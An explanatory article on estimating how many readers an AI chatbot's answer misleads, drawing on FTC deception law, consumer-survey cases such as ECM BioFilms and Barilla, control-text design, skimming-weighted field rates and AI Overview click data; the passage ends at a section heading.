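# Estimating what readers take away from AI outputs: human panels and simulated respondents

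## What does it mean to measure what readers take away from a text?

Measuring what readers take away from a text means finding out what they believe after reading it and how many of them believe it. Advertisers and regulators have long asked this about advertisements, which can mislead people without containing a false sentence. Answers from AI systems such as chatbots can mislead in the same way. A fact-checker can compare every sentence of an answer with the evidence and find no errors, even though some readers came away believing something untrue. Detecting those false beliefs requires questioning readers, or something that can stand in for them.

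Take an invented case. A user asks a chatbot whether a salt substitute would help with high blood pressure. The chatbot answers: "Yes. Salt substitutes replace part of the sodium in table salt with potassium. People who switched to them in clinical trials lowered their blood pressure, and most supermarkets sell them without a prescription." Each sentence is true. The answer leaves out a condition, though: extra potassium can be dangerous for people with kidney disease and for people on certain blood-pressure drugs, whose bodies clear it too slowly. Five readers might finish these lines with five different beliefs:

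- switching would probably lower my blood pressure (true for most people);
- anyone can use these products safely, since supermarkets sell them freely (false);
- the products are safe for me, and I have kidney disease (false, and dangerous);
- I can switch to the substitute and stop taking my tablets (false);
- the products work, but people with bad kidneys should avoid them (true, and held by a nurse who knew it already).

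A *takeaway* is a belief that a reader holds, or holds more firmly, because of reading a text. The nurse's knowledge about kidneys is not a takeaway, because she had it before she read the text. An *implied claim* is one that readers draw from a text although no sentence in it states it, such as "anyone can use these products safely". A *misreading* is a false takeaway. Calling a takeaway a misreading does not blame the reader, and the one who trusted the supermarket shelf reasoned sensibly enough from the information he had.

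In American advertising law, the *net impression* of a text is what it conveys as a whole, whatever its individual sentences state. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, relies on this idea throughout its Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983). The statement cites the FTC's decision on the painkiller Anacin, whose advertisements conveyed that science had proven the drug superior, although they generally did not use the word "established". It also cites the Listerine label, which put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that this placement conveyed a promise to cure or prevent colds.

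### The quantity to be estimated

The number that matters is the share of a named population that holds a false belief *k* because of a text, under stated reading conditions. In symbols, let B(t) equal 1 if a reader holds belief *k* after reading text *t*, and 0 if not. Let B(0) record in the same way whether that reader would have held *k* without the text. Then

share misled = Pr( B(t) = 1 and B(0) = 0 )

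for a reader picked at random from the population, reading under those conditions. Nobody can watch one person both read and not read the same text, so investigators compare people who read it with a second group who read a control text, a version without the suspect element.

The measured share depends on every part of this definition. The share of all adults who wrongly think the substitute is safe for damaged kidneys may differ a good deal from the share among people who asked a chatbot about blood pressure. The wording of *k* also matters, since "safe for anyone" and "safe for people with kidney disease" will get different answers. So does whether the count includes only readers who are sure or also those who think it probable. Reading conditions matter because a person who studies the whole answer has in effect read a different text from a person who sees "Yes" and closes the window.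 The FTC similarly recognizes that accurate body text in an advertisement may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline.

The text an AI system produces also varies. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and often a different one when the same user asks again, whereas a magazine advertisement is the same for every reader. An investigator must therefore decide whether to test one fixed answer or a sample of the system's answers to a question. With a sample, the share of readers misled is an average across those answers. Advertising has begun to vary between consumers too. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), the law professor Lauren Willis warns that sellers can now deceive many small groups of consumers in slightly different ways. Ceren Canal Aruoba, a consultant quoted in the same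 article, expects courts to rely more on consumer surveys as these groups shrink.

An average comprehension score is a poor measure of how many readers a text misled. Suppose people read the salt answer and take a ten-question quiz. On each of nine questions about what the answer states, 96 percent respond correctly. On the tenth, whether people with kidney disease can use the product safely, 75 percent do. The average score is (9 × 96 + 75) / 10, or about 94 percent. A second text whose readers get 94 percent right on every question earns about the same average. But a quarter of the first text's readers got the safety question wrong, a mistake that could put someone in hospital, compared with 6 percent of the second's. Without the tenth question, the first text would have scored 96 percent, higher than the second. An investigator therefore has to specify the false belief in advance and count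 the people who hold it.

### Why a minority of readers matters

Under American law, a text can be deceptive even if most readers understand it correctly, so it may not be enough that three quarters of the imagined readers got the kidney question right. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC adds in a note that a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it: "A material practice that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive." If a text conveys two meanings to reasonable people and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if the main message is accurate.

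Literally true statements can also deceive if they leave out information and readers reasonably form a false belief as a result. The FTC's statement cites a precedent that closely resembles the salt answer. In a 1965 case against the J.B. Williams company, the Commission held that it was material that a remedy for tiredness helped only the small minority of people whose tiredness came from a lack of iron. But the FTC also says that leaving out useful information is not deceptive in itself.

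The statement gives no percentage for "significant". It does set a floor of a kind, taken from a 1963 decision, *Heinz W. Kirchner*, in which the Commission observed that a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A seller is not liable because an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the audience unreasonably misunderstands. The test thus joins a count to a judgement about which readers are reasonable, and a survey can supply only the count. (For a practice aimed at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond.)

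Legal disputes give rough numbers for how many people an advertisement must mislead to count as deceptive. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order against the tyre maker Firestone and remarked that it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15 percent, or even 10 percent, of the buying public. More recently the legal scholar Tushnet, in *consumer false advertising plaintiffs can’t use surveys the way competitors can*, described figures of 34.2 and 27.5 percent as more than enough to win a false-advertising claim under the Lanham Act, the federal statute that lets companies sue their competitors. Neither remark is a fixed rule, but together they suggest that a method for measuring takeaways has to be dependable for misreadings that perhaps 10 to 25 percent of readers make.

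All this law concerns what sellers say about their products. A chatbot's advice about salt often isn't part of a sale, and readers may misunderstand it without any law being broken. The "significant minority" standard is still useful for judging such answers, because it comes from an institution that has had to decide in many cases how many misled people are too many.

### When the law asks for a survey

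The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC often relies on the text alone, considering the whole document, how its phrases relate to each other, and the nature of the claim and the transaction. Otherwise it requires extrinsic evidence, which is evidence from outside the text that reasonable people do draw the claim from it. This can be expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys, or copy tests, in which people see an advertisement and then answer questions about it. In *Leonard Porter*, the Commission dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska. Its staff had argued that buyers would take them for handmade native work but had presented no evidence that buyers did, and the Commission would not infer it from looking at the souvenirs.

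Later decisions clarified when the FTC needs evidence of how readers interpret an advertisement, according to the former FTC official Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*. He cites a 1992 appeals ruling against the food company Kraft, under which the Commission may rely on its own reading only where the implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face" of the advertisement. In *ECM BioFilms* (2017), consumer surveys established the implied claim. Private plaintiffs can sometimes win without a survey. Ritti (2025), in *Court upholds ‘Made in USA’ false ad award, injunction, without survey evidence*, reported that the Third Circuit had let both damages and an injunction stand without one. The salt answer would probably require evidence of how readers interpret it, because "safe for anyone" is a plausible inference but hardly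 one that every careful reader would see on the answer's face.

### One pasta label, two thresholds

A ruling of 30 September 2026 shows that the body of law matters a great deal. In *Sinatro v. Barilla America*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, shoppers complained that the words "Italy's #1 Brand of Pasta" led them to think that the pasta was made in Italy from Italian ingredients. Barilla made it in the United States, as the side of the box disclosed. Tushnet recounts that the plaintiffs' survey asked about a single meaning. In that survey, 57 percent of respondents agreed that the statement communicates that the ingredients come from Italy, 32.3 percent disagreed and 10.7 percent were not sure.

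Barilla's expert repeated the survey with five possible meanings instead of one. This time, 84.0 percent of respondents agreed that the brand is the most popular in Italy, and 42.3 percent agreed that the ingredients come from there. Because these figures total more than 100 percent, at least 26 percent must have accepted both meanings. A reader can take away several messages from the same text, so a question that forces people to pick the "main" one would miss many who also took away a false one.

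The expert then removed respondents whom he classed as inattentive or confused. Removing those who thought "non-GMO" means gluten-free lowered the Italian-ingredients figure to 34.2 percent. It fell to 27.5 percent once he also removed those who took the slogan to mean that Barilla is Italy's oldest pasta maker. The majority reading hardly moved, from 84.0 to 83.5 percent. Tushnet objects that this is one way of declaring real consumers unreasonable. Some of the people he removed may have been clicking at random, but the example shows that a cleaning rule that barely changes the majority's answer can remove a third of the minority that the survey was meant to find.

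The court excluded the plaintiffs' survey as biased, reasoning that a question about one meaning steers people towards it. It then ruled for Barilla on a point that no survey percentage could have changed. Under the consumer-protection precedents it applied, a front label is actionable despite a correct side label only if it is "unambiguously" deceptive, and a label is ambiguous if reasonable consumers would "necessarily require more information" before settling on its meaning. According to Koester's *Let's Be Reasonable*, the usual question in food-label cases is whether a label would deceive a significant portion of consumers acting reasonably, which sounds close to the FTC's wording. In *Sinatro*, however, reasonableness was a separate test, applied regardless of what a substantial number of shoppers thought. Tushnet traces this difference to how the suits work. A competitor may add up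 its losses across a varied public, while consumer plaintiffs rely on a presumption that everyone was likely to be deceived, so courts ask more of them, though she notes that logic does not strictly require this. For anyone who measures takeaways, this means reporting the share misled, with the questions and exclusions behind it, and keeping the legal threshold separate from the estimate.

### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

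The same question of evidence now arises for AI companies. On 1 July 2026 the FTC released a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which an executive order of December 2025 had called for. According to the draft, AI companies have told the public, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to give the best output possible within technical and resource limits, so a company that steers outputs towards some other goal without saying so may deceive its users. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) referred to "undisclosed ideological objectives" and named Colorado's AI law as one that appears to push companies into such steering.

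Sayyed agrees that Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on deceptive practices, covers AI products, but he objects that the draft asserts what consumers expect without evidence. Its main empirical support is a press report that more than 90 percent of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. He argues that this may show that people rely on the answers, but it does not show what they believe about the goals behind a system's training. People might rely just as heavily on a system that they expect to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. He also regards slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, boasts that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. He asks for copy tests, surveys or consumer testimony for each company.

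The evidence supports him, though no survey supports his own account of what users might expect either. Both sides are making claims about what share of a population infers a particular claim from particular words, and a well-run survey could test them. The FTC had not finalized the proposal or said when it might, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*, which appeared after comments closed on 31 July 2026.

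### Panels of people and panels of models

The established way to estimate the share of readers a text misleads is a *comprehension panel*, a group of people who read the text and then answer questions about what it told them. Panels record the beliefs of actual readers, but they cost money and take time, and it takes many people to estimate the size of a small minority precisely. If 15 percent of a population would misread a text, a random sample of 300 will usually put the figure between 11 and 19 percent. A company whose chatbot writes millions of answers a day can afford to test very few of them this way.

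*Simulated respondents* could remove that limit. A simulated respondent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that an investigator prompts or trains to answer a survey as a described person would, such as a retired bus driver of 68 with high blood pressure and little interest in chemistry. If it is given a text to read before the questions, it becomes a *simulated reader*. An investigator can run thousands of simulated readers on a new answer within minutes, cheaply, and long before the public sees it. Whether their answers match those of real people has to be tested. Matching the average reader would not be enough, because a simulation that reproduced only the sensible majority would give an estimate of zero for the number of people misled by the salt answer.

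## How does a human panel measure what a text implies?

To measure an implied claim, investigators randomly assign panel members to the tested text or the control text and ask both groups the same questions. The *net misreading rate* is the share of the test group that holds the false belief minus the share of the control group that holds it. *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases* (Giri and Herscovici, 2023) describes the same design for disputes between competing advertisers. The two versions of the advertisement differ only in the disputed feature, so investigators can attribute any difference in the answers to that feature.

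The subtraction works only if both shares count real beliefs. People guess, questions suggest answers to them, and whoever sorts the answers has to make choices. Each step of the design keeps one of these problems from distorting the result. Most of these errors appeared in the four surveys at issue in the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of ECM Biofilms, Inc.* (2015), a case about what people understand "biodegradable" to mean on plastic.

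### The people and the texts

The panel has to resemble the people whose beliefs are in question. In *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, a chapter of a manual for American judges, Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) expect anyone who offers a survey in court to describe the relevant population, explain how they drew the sample, and give evidence that respondents were attentive and honest. For the salt answer, the population might be adults who would ask a chatbot about blood pressure. If the false belief is "the products are safe for me, and I have kidney disease", only people with kidney disease can hold it, so investigators would have to recruit them specially.

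With a chatbot, investigators have to sample answers as well as readers. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers to the salt question mislead 5 percent of readers, and the other half, which leave out the warning, mislead 35 percent. The average is 20 percent, but a panel of 300 that reads a single answer will produce an estimate near 5 or 35 percent. If the 300 people read 30 answers, with ten people to each, the estimate centres on 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 points either way. If every reader sees a different answer, the interval shrinks to about 4.5 points either way, as narrow as for one fixed text. But with only one reader per answer, investigators can't tell which answers misled people. To find out, they can sort the answers beforehand, for instance by whether they mention kidneys, and compare the groups.

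The sample of texts should also cover the different ways people phrase the request. Investigators should record the model version and the date, since the company may replace the model before anyone reads the results.

Panel members should see the text as a user would, with the user's question above it, because an answer like "Yes" implies nothing without the question. Even then, requiring people to read the text departs from ordinary use. Panel members should also not be told what the survey is for. In 2010 the research firm Synovate told 2,000 participants that its client was trying to develop products that would help the environment. It then told them that ordinary plastic takes hundreds of years to decompose, before asking what would be a reasonable time for a "biodegradable" package to do so. The Federal Trade Commission refused to rely on the answers because the questionnaire had given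 participants a point of comparison that a shopper would not have had.

### Open, filter and closed questions

The interview starts with an open question, such as "What did this answer tell you, or suggest to you, about salt substitutes?" Readers reply in their own words, so the investigator cannot have planted the misreading. But people leave out much of what they believe, so a false belief that few mention may still be common. In an earlier FTC case about Aspercreme, a rub for sore muscles that contained no aspirin, only 2.9 to 5 percent of respondents mentioned aspirin without prompting. When prompted, 22.2 percent said that Aspercreme contained aspirin, while 4.8 and 6.3 percent said the same of two comparable products.

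The investigator next asks a filter question to separate readers who have a view from those who would make one up when asked. The investigator might ask, "Did the answer say or suggest anything about who can use these products safely?" and continue only with people who say yes. That wording works badly when the answer misleads by omission, because a reader who saw no warning and concluded that anyone can use the products may truthfully say no and not be counted. It is safer to ask about the reader's own opinion, for example, "Do you have a view on whether some people should avoid these products?"

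The remaining readers then answer closed questions that state the suspected belief directly, mixed in with true statements and with false ones that the text doesn't support. Readers who agree with the unsupported statements are probably agreeing with everything. The closed questions come last because they reveal what the investigator is looking for.

The answer options can also steer people. In 2006 a telephone survey for the American Plastics Council asked about 1,000 people for the longest time that a package labelled "biodegradable" should take to decompose. Four of the six options were a year or less, and 60 percent of respondents chose one of those four. The Commission had relied on this survey for its guidance to advertisers, but in *ECM* it set the result aside, partly because the options may have pulled people towards short times. Small changes of wording matter as well. When a later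 survey asked the same question without fixed options, 89 percent of those who named a time said five years or less, compared with 79 percent when the question used "would" instead of "should".

A "don't know" option lets readers who have no belief say so instead of guessing. The total must still include them. If 60 of 300 readers give the false answer and another 60 say they don't know, the text misled at most 20 percent of the group. Leaving out those who don't know would raise that figure to 25 percent.

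Finally, coders sort the open answers into categories. They should not know which text a person read or which result the client hopes for, because many answers are ambiguous. "Fine for most people" might come from a reader who understood that there are exceptions or from one who was only being cautious. A coder who knows that the reply came from the tested group may favor one reading without noticing. Written rules, fixed before the answers arrive, further reduce this bias.

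### The net rate and its margin of error

Suppose 60 of 300 readers of the salt answer (20 percent) believe that anyone can use substitutes safely, and 15 of 300 readers of the control text (5 percent) believe the same. The net misreading rate is the difference, 15 percentage points. The control readers who believe it guessed, weren't paying attention or already held the belief. Readers were assigned to texts at random, so the group that read the salt answer should include about as many such people.

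Both shares come from samples, so the difference has a margin of error. Its standard error is

√( 0.20 × 0.80 / 300 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 300 ) = 0.026

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of about 5 points either way, from 9.8 to 20.2.

This result is good evidence that the rate exceeds 10 percent, the lower of the two rough legal thresholds, but it is not quite conclusive because the interval still includes 10. If the true rate is 15 percent, two groups of 300 readers have only about an even chance of producing an interval entirely above 10. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 650 readers in each group. The survey can't show whether the rate is above or below the higher threshold, 15 percent, because the estimate is exactly 15. If the true rate is also exactly 15, surveying more readers won't resolve this, however many are added.

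The net rate can also be lower than the share of readers the text misled, because some readers may start with the false belief and drop it as they read. When the comparison group reads nothing, the net rate equals the share who picked up the belief from the text minus the share who dropped it. If 18 percent picked it up and 3 percent dropped it, the net rate would be 15 percent.

### ECM BioFilms

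ECM BioFilms, an Ohio company, sold an additive that it said would make plastic biodegrade. Manufacturers put a tree logo with the words "ECM Biodegradable" on bags, containers and other goods. ECM also claimed that treated plastic would break down completely in a landfill within nine months to five years, which experts for both ECM and the FTC agreed was untrue. The harder dispute was about the word "biodegradable" by itself. The FTC's lawyers argued that it implied complete breakdown within a reasonably short time, meaning about one year or at most five. ECM replied that the word names a process and implies no speed.

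An administrative law judge found in January 2015 that the lawyers had not proved the implied claim, and both sides appealed to the Commission. The commissioners agreed with him that nobody could determine a particular number of years from the label alone, so the decision depended on the surveys.

Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, ran the main survey for the FTC's side. He used Google Consumer Surveys, which blocked people from a web page until they answered a question or paid. Each person answered only one question. Frederick collected almost 29,000 answers to about 60 questions, but each group in the key comparisons had only 200 to 268 people. Some people saw or read about a plastic item with a "biodegradable" label, and others saw or read about the same kind of item without one. Both groups typed how long they thought the item would take to decompose.

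The first three columns of figures below concern breakdown within five years. Frederick calculated the percentages from answers that gave both a number and a unit of time.

| Item | With label | Without label | Difference, five years | Difference, five years, all answers counted | Difference, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food container | 56% | 21% | 35 points | 28 points | 18 points |
| Bag | 57% | 25% | 32 points | 20 points | 25 points |
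| Water bottle (two logos) | 67–70% | 18% | 49–52 points | 31–36 points | 34–41 points |
| Package | 64% | 22% | 42 points | not reported | 30 points |

The share of respondents who expected the bag to break down within a year was roughly 13 percent without the label and roughly 38 percent with it.

ECM objected to nearly everything about this survey. It said that "how long?" presupposes an answer in years, that people would type anything to get past the pop-up, and that Frederick's coders knew about the lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission answered that fewer than 1 percent of replies were obvious protests, that Frederick had reached similar results with a dozen phrasings, and that respondents who saw only one question could not have picked up hints from an earlier one. It defended the unblinded coding on the grounds that Frederick's mechanical rule left coders little to decide and that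 there was no sign they had departed from it. That is a fair reply for answers such as "2 years", though blinding the coders would have taken little effort.

The same rule also discarded 28 percent of all responses, including "it depends" and "I don't know", because it accepted only answers with a number and a unit. The commissioners therefore recalculated the main comparisons as if none of the people who gave those responses expected breakdown within five years. The fifth column shows the recalculated differences. Including these people in the denominator cut the bag's difference substantially, from 32 points to 20, but the result still held.

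ECM also argued that the survey was not a properly controlled experiment, and Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen developed this point in a partial dissent. The FTC's lawyers had presented the survey as an experiment only after the Commission asked for further briefs, and Frederick had not designed the questions for that purpose. The best-controlled pair of questions about the bag used identical wording under two pictures that differed only in the ECM logo. With all answers counted, the logo raised the five-year share by only 10 points and the one-year share by 5. Frederick had set this pair aside because the lettering was too small to read on many screens, and relied instead on a second version in which the question also stated that the bag "bears the symbol 'ECM biodegradable'". At the other extreme, the water bottle with a generic logo produced differences of 52 points in the five-year share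 and 41 in the one-year share.

The majority was right that lettering nobody can read conveys nothing. But a question that spells out the label also directs attention to it, which doesn't happen when someone is shopping. Using a bigger picture and asking the same question under both versions would have separated these two explanations. The choice matters when a result is near a threshold. With groups of this size, the 20-point difference for the bag has a 95 percent interval of very roughly 12 to 28, entirely above 10 percent, while the interval for the 10-point difference is roughly 2 to 18, which includes 10 percent.

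### The respondent's own survey

ECM's expert, the marketing professor David Stewart, interviewed 400 people by landline telephone. He had first screened out 68 people who had not bought anything plastic in the past month and 39 who did not, in his view, understand the word "biodegradable". He described the remaining respondents as knowledgeable consumers with sophisticated views. The commissioners objected that the word can also deceive people who misunderstand it. Like the exclusions in the pasta case, this screening risked removing some of the people the survey should have counted.

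Stewart began with an open question: "When you hear the term 'biodegradable' what does that mean to you?" In their answers, 82 percent said something about decomposition or breaking down. ECM counted only 3 percent who named a specific time, and argued that this proved the word implies no speed. The commissioners found that 18 percent had used the word "time", mostly in the phrase "over time". They also noted that 95 percent agreed that biodegradability helps the environment when Stewart asked, although only about a quarter had mentioned such a benefit unprompted. Frederick compared ECM's inference to asking people what "melt" means and concluding, from how few mention time, that they have no idea how long an ice cube lasts.

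Later in the interview, Stewart asked how long "something" biodegradable would take to decompose. The most common answer, from 39 percent, was that it depends on the product. Of those who named a time, 64 percent said five years or less. Stewart calculated that this group made up 23 percent of all 400 respondents. He also asked whether different types of products take different lengths of time to decompose, and 98 percent said yes. ECM emphasized that figure, but someone can believe that steel outlasts a banana peel and still expect a bag labelled biodegradable to decompose within five years.

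### How the Commission and the court ruled

The Federal Trade Commission ruled in October 2015 that the unqualified word "biodegradable" implied breakdown within five years to at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers. It said that between 10 and 22 percent had been enough in earlier cases. The Commission gave Frederick's survey the most weight because it was the only one that compared labelled with unlabelled products, and it treated Stewart's survey as supporting evidence. It also relied on evidence that ECM had meant the word to suggest breakdown in a short time.

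The commissioners disagreed about whether a control is necessary in principle. The majority held that open-ended questions do not require one, and that the law does not generally require separating an advertisement's meaning from what consumers already believed. About a quarter of those who named a time expected even an unlabelled bag to break down within five years. Ohlhausen pointed out that if such a share is enough without subtracting a control result, the maker of an ordinary bag might be deceiving people by failing to correct them. Her argument is the stronger one for measuring takeaways, since a belief that people hold without the text is not a takeaway. It helps ECM less, because most of Frederick's controlled comparisons still show a sizeable effect.

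In March 2017 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit denied ECM's petition in *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. Writing for the court, Stranch (2017) used the lower figures, which include the discarded answers. The label had raised the five-year share from 13 percent to between 44 and 49 percent for the bottle, from 16 to 44 for the container, and from 21 to 41 for the bag. ECM argued that consumers who hold this belief are unreasonable because it is unscientific. The court replied that reasonableness does not depend on scientific accuracy, and added that some plastics manufacturers had also accepted the five-year claim.

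The court asked only whether a reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate, which is a lower bar than showing that the claim is more likely true than not. It did not decide which survey was better. Stranch held that Stewart's 23 percent met this test by itself, so any faults in Frederick's work didn't matter. That may be sound law, but the 23 percent is weak as a measurement because Stewart had no control group. In Frederick's survey, between 13 and 21 percent of people gave the same five-year answer about the unlabelled bottle, container and bag. Those figures can't be subtracted directly from Stewart's, because Stewart asked about "something" biodegradable rather than plastic, but they show how much of a raw 23 percent might be prior belief.

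### What should the control text be?

In *ECM* the control was obvious because the product either had the label or didn't. In other cases the investigator has to design a control, and that choice can determine the result. One example is a dispute between the bank PNC and Plaid, a company whose software connects bank accounts to payment apps. PNC complained that Plaid's login screens used PNC's trademarks, which made customers think they were dealing with the bank. *Court accepts survey with disclaimer control that causes 38% confusion* (Tushnet, 2024) describes the survey that PNC's expert, Kivetz, ran to prove this.

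Kivetz showed participants a short video of the payment app Venmo as it looked in 2019, followed by the screens on which a user would connect an account. The control group saw a mock-up that had only Plaid's branding, plus a disclaimer. He then asked which company provided the screen where users enter their bank login details, and whether that company had a business connection with, or approval from, another company. In the test group, 79 percent gave answers that counted as confusion with PNC, compared with 38.1 percent of the control group. Kivetz subtracted the control rate from the test rate and reported a net rate of 41.3 percent (the 79 is rounded).

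Plaid argued that the control mock-up looked so different from the real screens that it confused too few people, which would inflate the net confusion rate. In August 2024 the federal court in western Pennsylvania admitted the survey and left the objection to the jury. The judge observed that the control still confused nearly two in five people, so it had hardly steered them away from thinking of PNC. The mock-up also resembled the screen Plaid was using by then.

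The control group's 38 percent rate limits what subtraction can reveal, because it left only 62 percent of people for the tested screens to confuse. If those screens confused everyone whom the mock-up would have confused, they also confused about two-thirds of the rest, a much larger effect than 41 points suggests. But Tushnet relates an argument by the legal scholar Richard Craswell that such a control can still be the correct one. Craswell reasons that choosing a control implicitly weighs benefits against drawbacks, so the control should be the least confusing version that is still worth having. If people will misunderstand any workable way of connecting a bank account to an app, and the service should continue, then the company is responsible only for confusion beyond that unavoidable level.

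For a chatbot's answer, this means that the control should be the best answer the system could reasonably have given. The salt answer misleads by leaving something out, so there may be no suspect sentence to delete. Three controls are possible, and they answer different questions. Take some invented figures, in which 25 percent of those who read the original answer believe that anyone can use the product safely:

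- With no text at all, 12 percent believe it. The net rate is 13 points, the effect of reading the answer rather than nothing.
- With the remark about supermarkets removed, 20 percent believe it. The net rate is 5 points, the effect of that remark.
- With a sentence added about kidney disease and blood-pressure drugs, 6 percent believe it. The net rate is 19 points, the effect of leaving out the warning.

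By Craswell's reasoning, the third control is the right comparison, provided that the one extra sentence is worth adding, as it surely is here. The choice would be harder if preventing the misreading took eight warnings, since readers might then give up on a treatment that would help most of them. A company accused of misleading users would have reason to prefer the second control, which makes its answer look almost harmless.

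When investigators sample many answers to the same prompt, each answer needs its own control. If an editor made these controls one by one, the editor's judgement would affect the result. Investigators can avoid this by applying a fixed rule, such as adding the same warning in the same place to every answer that lacks it. They should choose the rule before they collect any data and publish it with the net rate.

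## Does a panel made to read the text answer for people who skim it?

In a *forced exposure* design, participants must look at a text before they answer any questions. This shows how people understand the text once they have read it, but the share it misleads in ordinary use can be very different. A paid panel member who sees the salt answer on an otherwise empty screen will probably read to the end. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question in a supermarket aisle may read only "Yes" and put the box in the basket. A control text doesn't remove this difference, because the control group also reads more attentively than the public does.

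The error can go in either direction. Suppose the chatbot's long answer about salt substitutes ends with a warning about kidney disease. Nearly everyone on the panel would reach the warning, and few would finish believing that anyone can use the product. Many ordinary users would stop before it, so the panel would understate the misreading. Now suppose the answer begins with clear, accurate advice and the misleading remark about supermarkets comes in the eighth paragraph. Some panel members would draw the wrong conclusion from the remark, but most users would never get that far, so the panel would overstate the misreading. A question that repeats the suspect words makes the overstatement worse, as may have happened when Frederick's question in the *ECM* case spelled out the barely legible logo.

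Forced exposure is still the right design for some purposes. A company choosing between two wordings of a warning wants to know which one people understand better when they read it, and people who skip the warning can't help answer that. But it is a mistake to report the result as the share of the public that the text misled, because the public, unlike the panel, isn't made to read it.

### Adding up the ways of reading

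Investigators who know how people read a text can correct for this. They divide users into groups by how they read, for instance those who stop after the first line, those who skim and those who read everything. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of users who read in way *i*, and *m*ᵢ the share of that group who hold the false belief afterwards. Then

field misreading rate = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ

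where the *w*'s add up to 1.

Suppose half the users of the long answer with the warning in its last line skim it, and 30 percent of them misread it. The other half read it fully, and 8 percent of them misread it. The misreading rate in the field is then 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 8 = 19 percent. A forced panel, in which everyone reads fully, would measure only 8 percent and wrongly put the answer below the rough legal threshold of 10 percent.

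The formula is useful even without knowing exactly how many users skim. With these misreading rates, the field rate passes 10 percent once about 9 percent of users skim, and 15 percent once about 32 percent do. An investigator who is sure only that at least a third of users skim can conclude that the field rate is above 15 percent.

Suppose that 20 percent of users reach the misleading remark in the answer's eighth paragraph, and that 40 percent of them form the false belief. Of the 80 percent who stop earlier, suppose that 5 percent already held that belief before they asked. The field rate is then 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 percent, while a panel made to read the whole answer would report 40 percent.

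Net rates need the same weighting. Suppose the control text for the first example has the warning in its opening line, and 7 percent of skimmers and 5 percent of full readers still hold the false belief. The control's field rate is then 6 percent, so the net rate in the field is 19 − 6 = 13 points. The forced panel would find 8 − 5 = 3 points. This calculation assumes that the same share of people skim each version. If the control opened with a long list of warnings, more people might stop reading early, and investigators would need separate shares for each text.

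The misreading rates pose a harder problem because people choose how to read. A nurse may skim the salt answer because she knows the subject, while a newly diagnosed patient studies every line. If investigators pick half of a panel at random and make them skim, they learn how often people in general misread a skimmed answer. That rate might be 30 percent when the rate among people who skim by choice is only 20 percent. Using the lower rate would reduce the field rate to 14 percent. Assigned skimming could also underestimate misreading if the people who skim by choice are mostly those who find the text difficult. Ideally, investigators would measure the rates among people who read in their own way, and record how they read.

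### What tracking data show

The best-known tracking figures concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began to place above many of its search results in 2024. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58 percent of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* gives the main results, which come from nearly 69,000 searches:

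| What the user did | Searches with an AI summary | Searches without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source inside the summary | 1% | does not apply |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also reports source clicks on about 1 percent of visits, based on one month of browsing by 900 American panelists. It appears to use the same data, so it should not count as independent confirmation. The paper cites earlier research that found AI Overviews in 84 percent of search results about baby care and pregnancy, where missing a warning could cause harm.

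These figures matter most when the correction appears only in a source. Suppose a summary omits the kidney warning, its linked pages include it, and 30 percent of people who read only the summary misread it. Even if the linked pages correct the 1 percent who open them, the misreading rate in the field falls only to 0.99 × 30 = 29.7 percent. If every ordinary search result also carries the warning and corrects the 8 percent who click one, the rate is still about 27 percent. A panel that had to read the summary and its sources would show a rate near zero.

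The comparison between searches with and without a summary is weaker evidence. Google decides which searches get a summary, and those questions may need fewer clicks anyway, so the summary may not be the reason people clicked less. Browsing records also don't show how much of the summary anyone read, because someone who read every word and then closed the window leaves the same record as someone who read only five. The figures date from March 2025, and Google may have since changed how it displays summaries and their links.

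Eye movements come closer to showing what people read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a paper on using readers' behaviour to train language models, analysed gaze and mouse movements from people reading the models' answers. Some saw one answer, and others saw two side by side. On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. When there were two answers, they concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one, while on the left-hand one their attention settled nearer the top middle, around the end of the first line and the start of the lines below. They also read the left-hand answer faster.

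The pattern also changed with the length of the answer. People reached the end of a short answer quickly and then went back over it. Forced exposure therefore probably distorts the results little for a three-sentence answer, such as the original salt answer, and more for a long one with its warning at the bottom. The effect of position is a reason to show panel members the answer in the chatbot's real layout, on a phone if that is what most users use.

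Gaze data has limits. People comparing two answers for a study have more reason to read both than someone with a passing question. A reader can also look at a warning without taking it in. And average gaze data can't be used to work out the shares in the formula, because the average may look the same whether half the people read everything or everyone reads half.

### Designs between forced and natural reading

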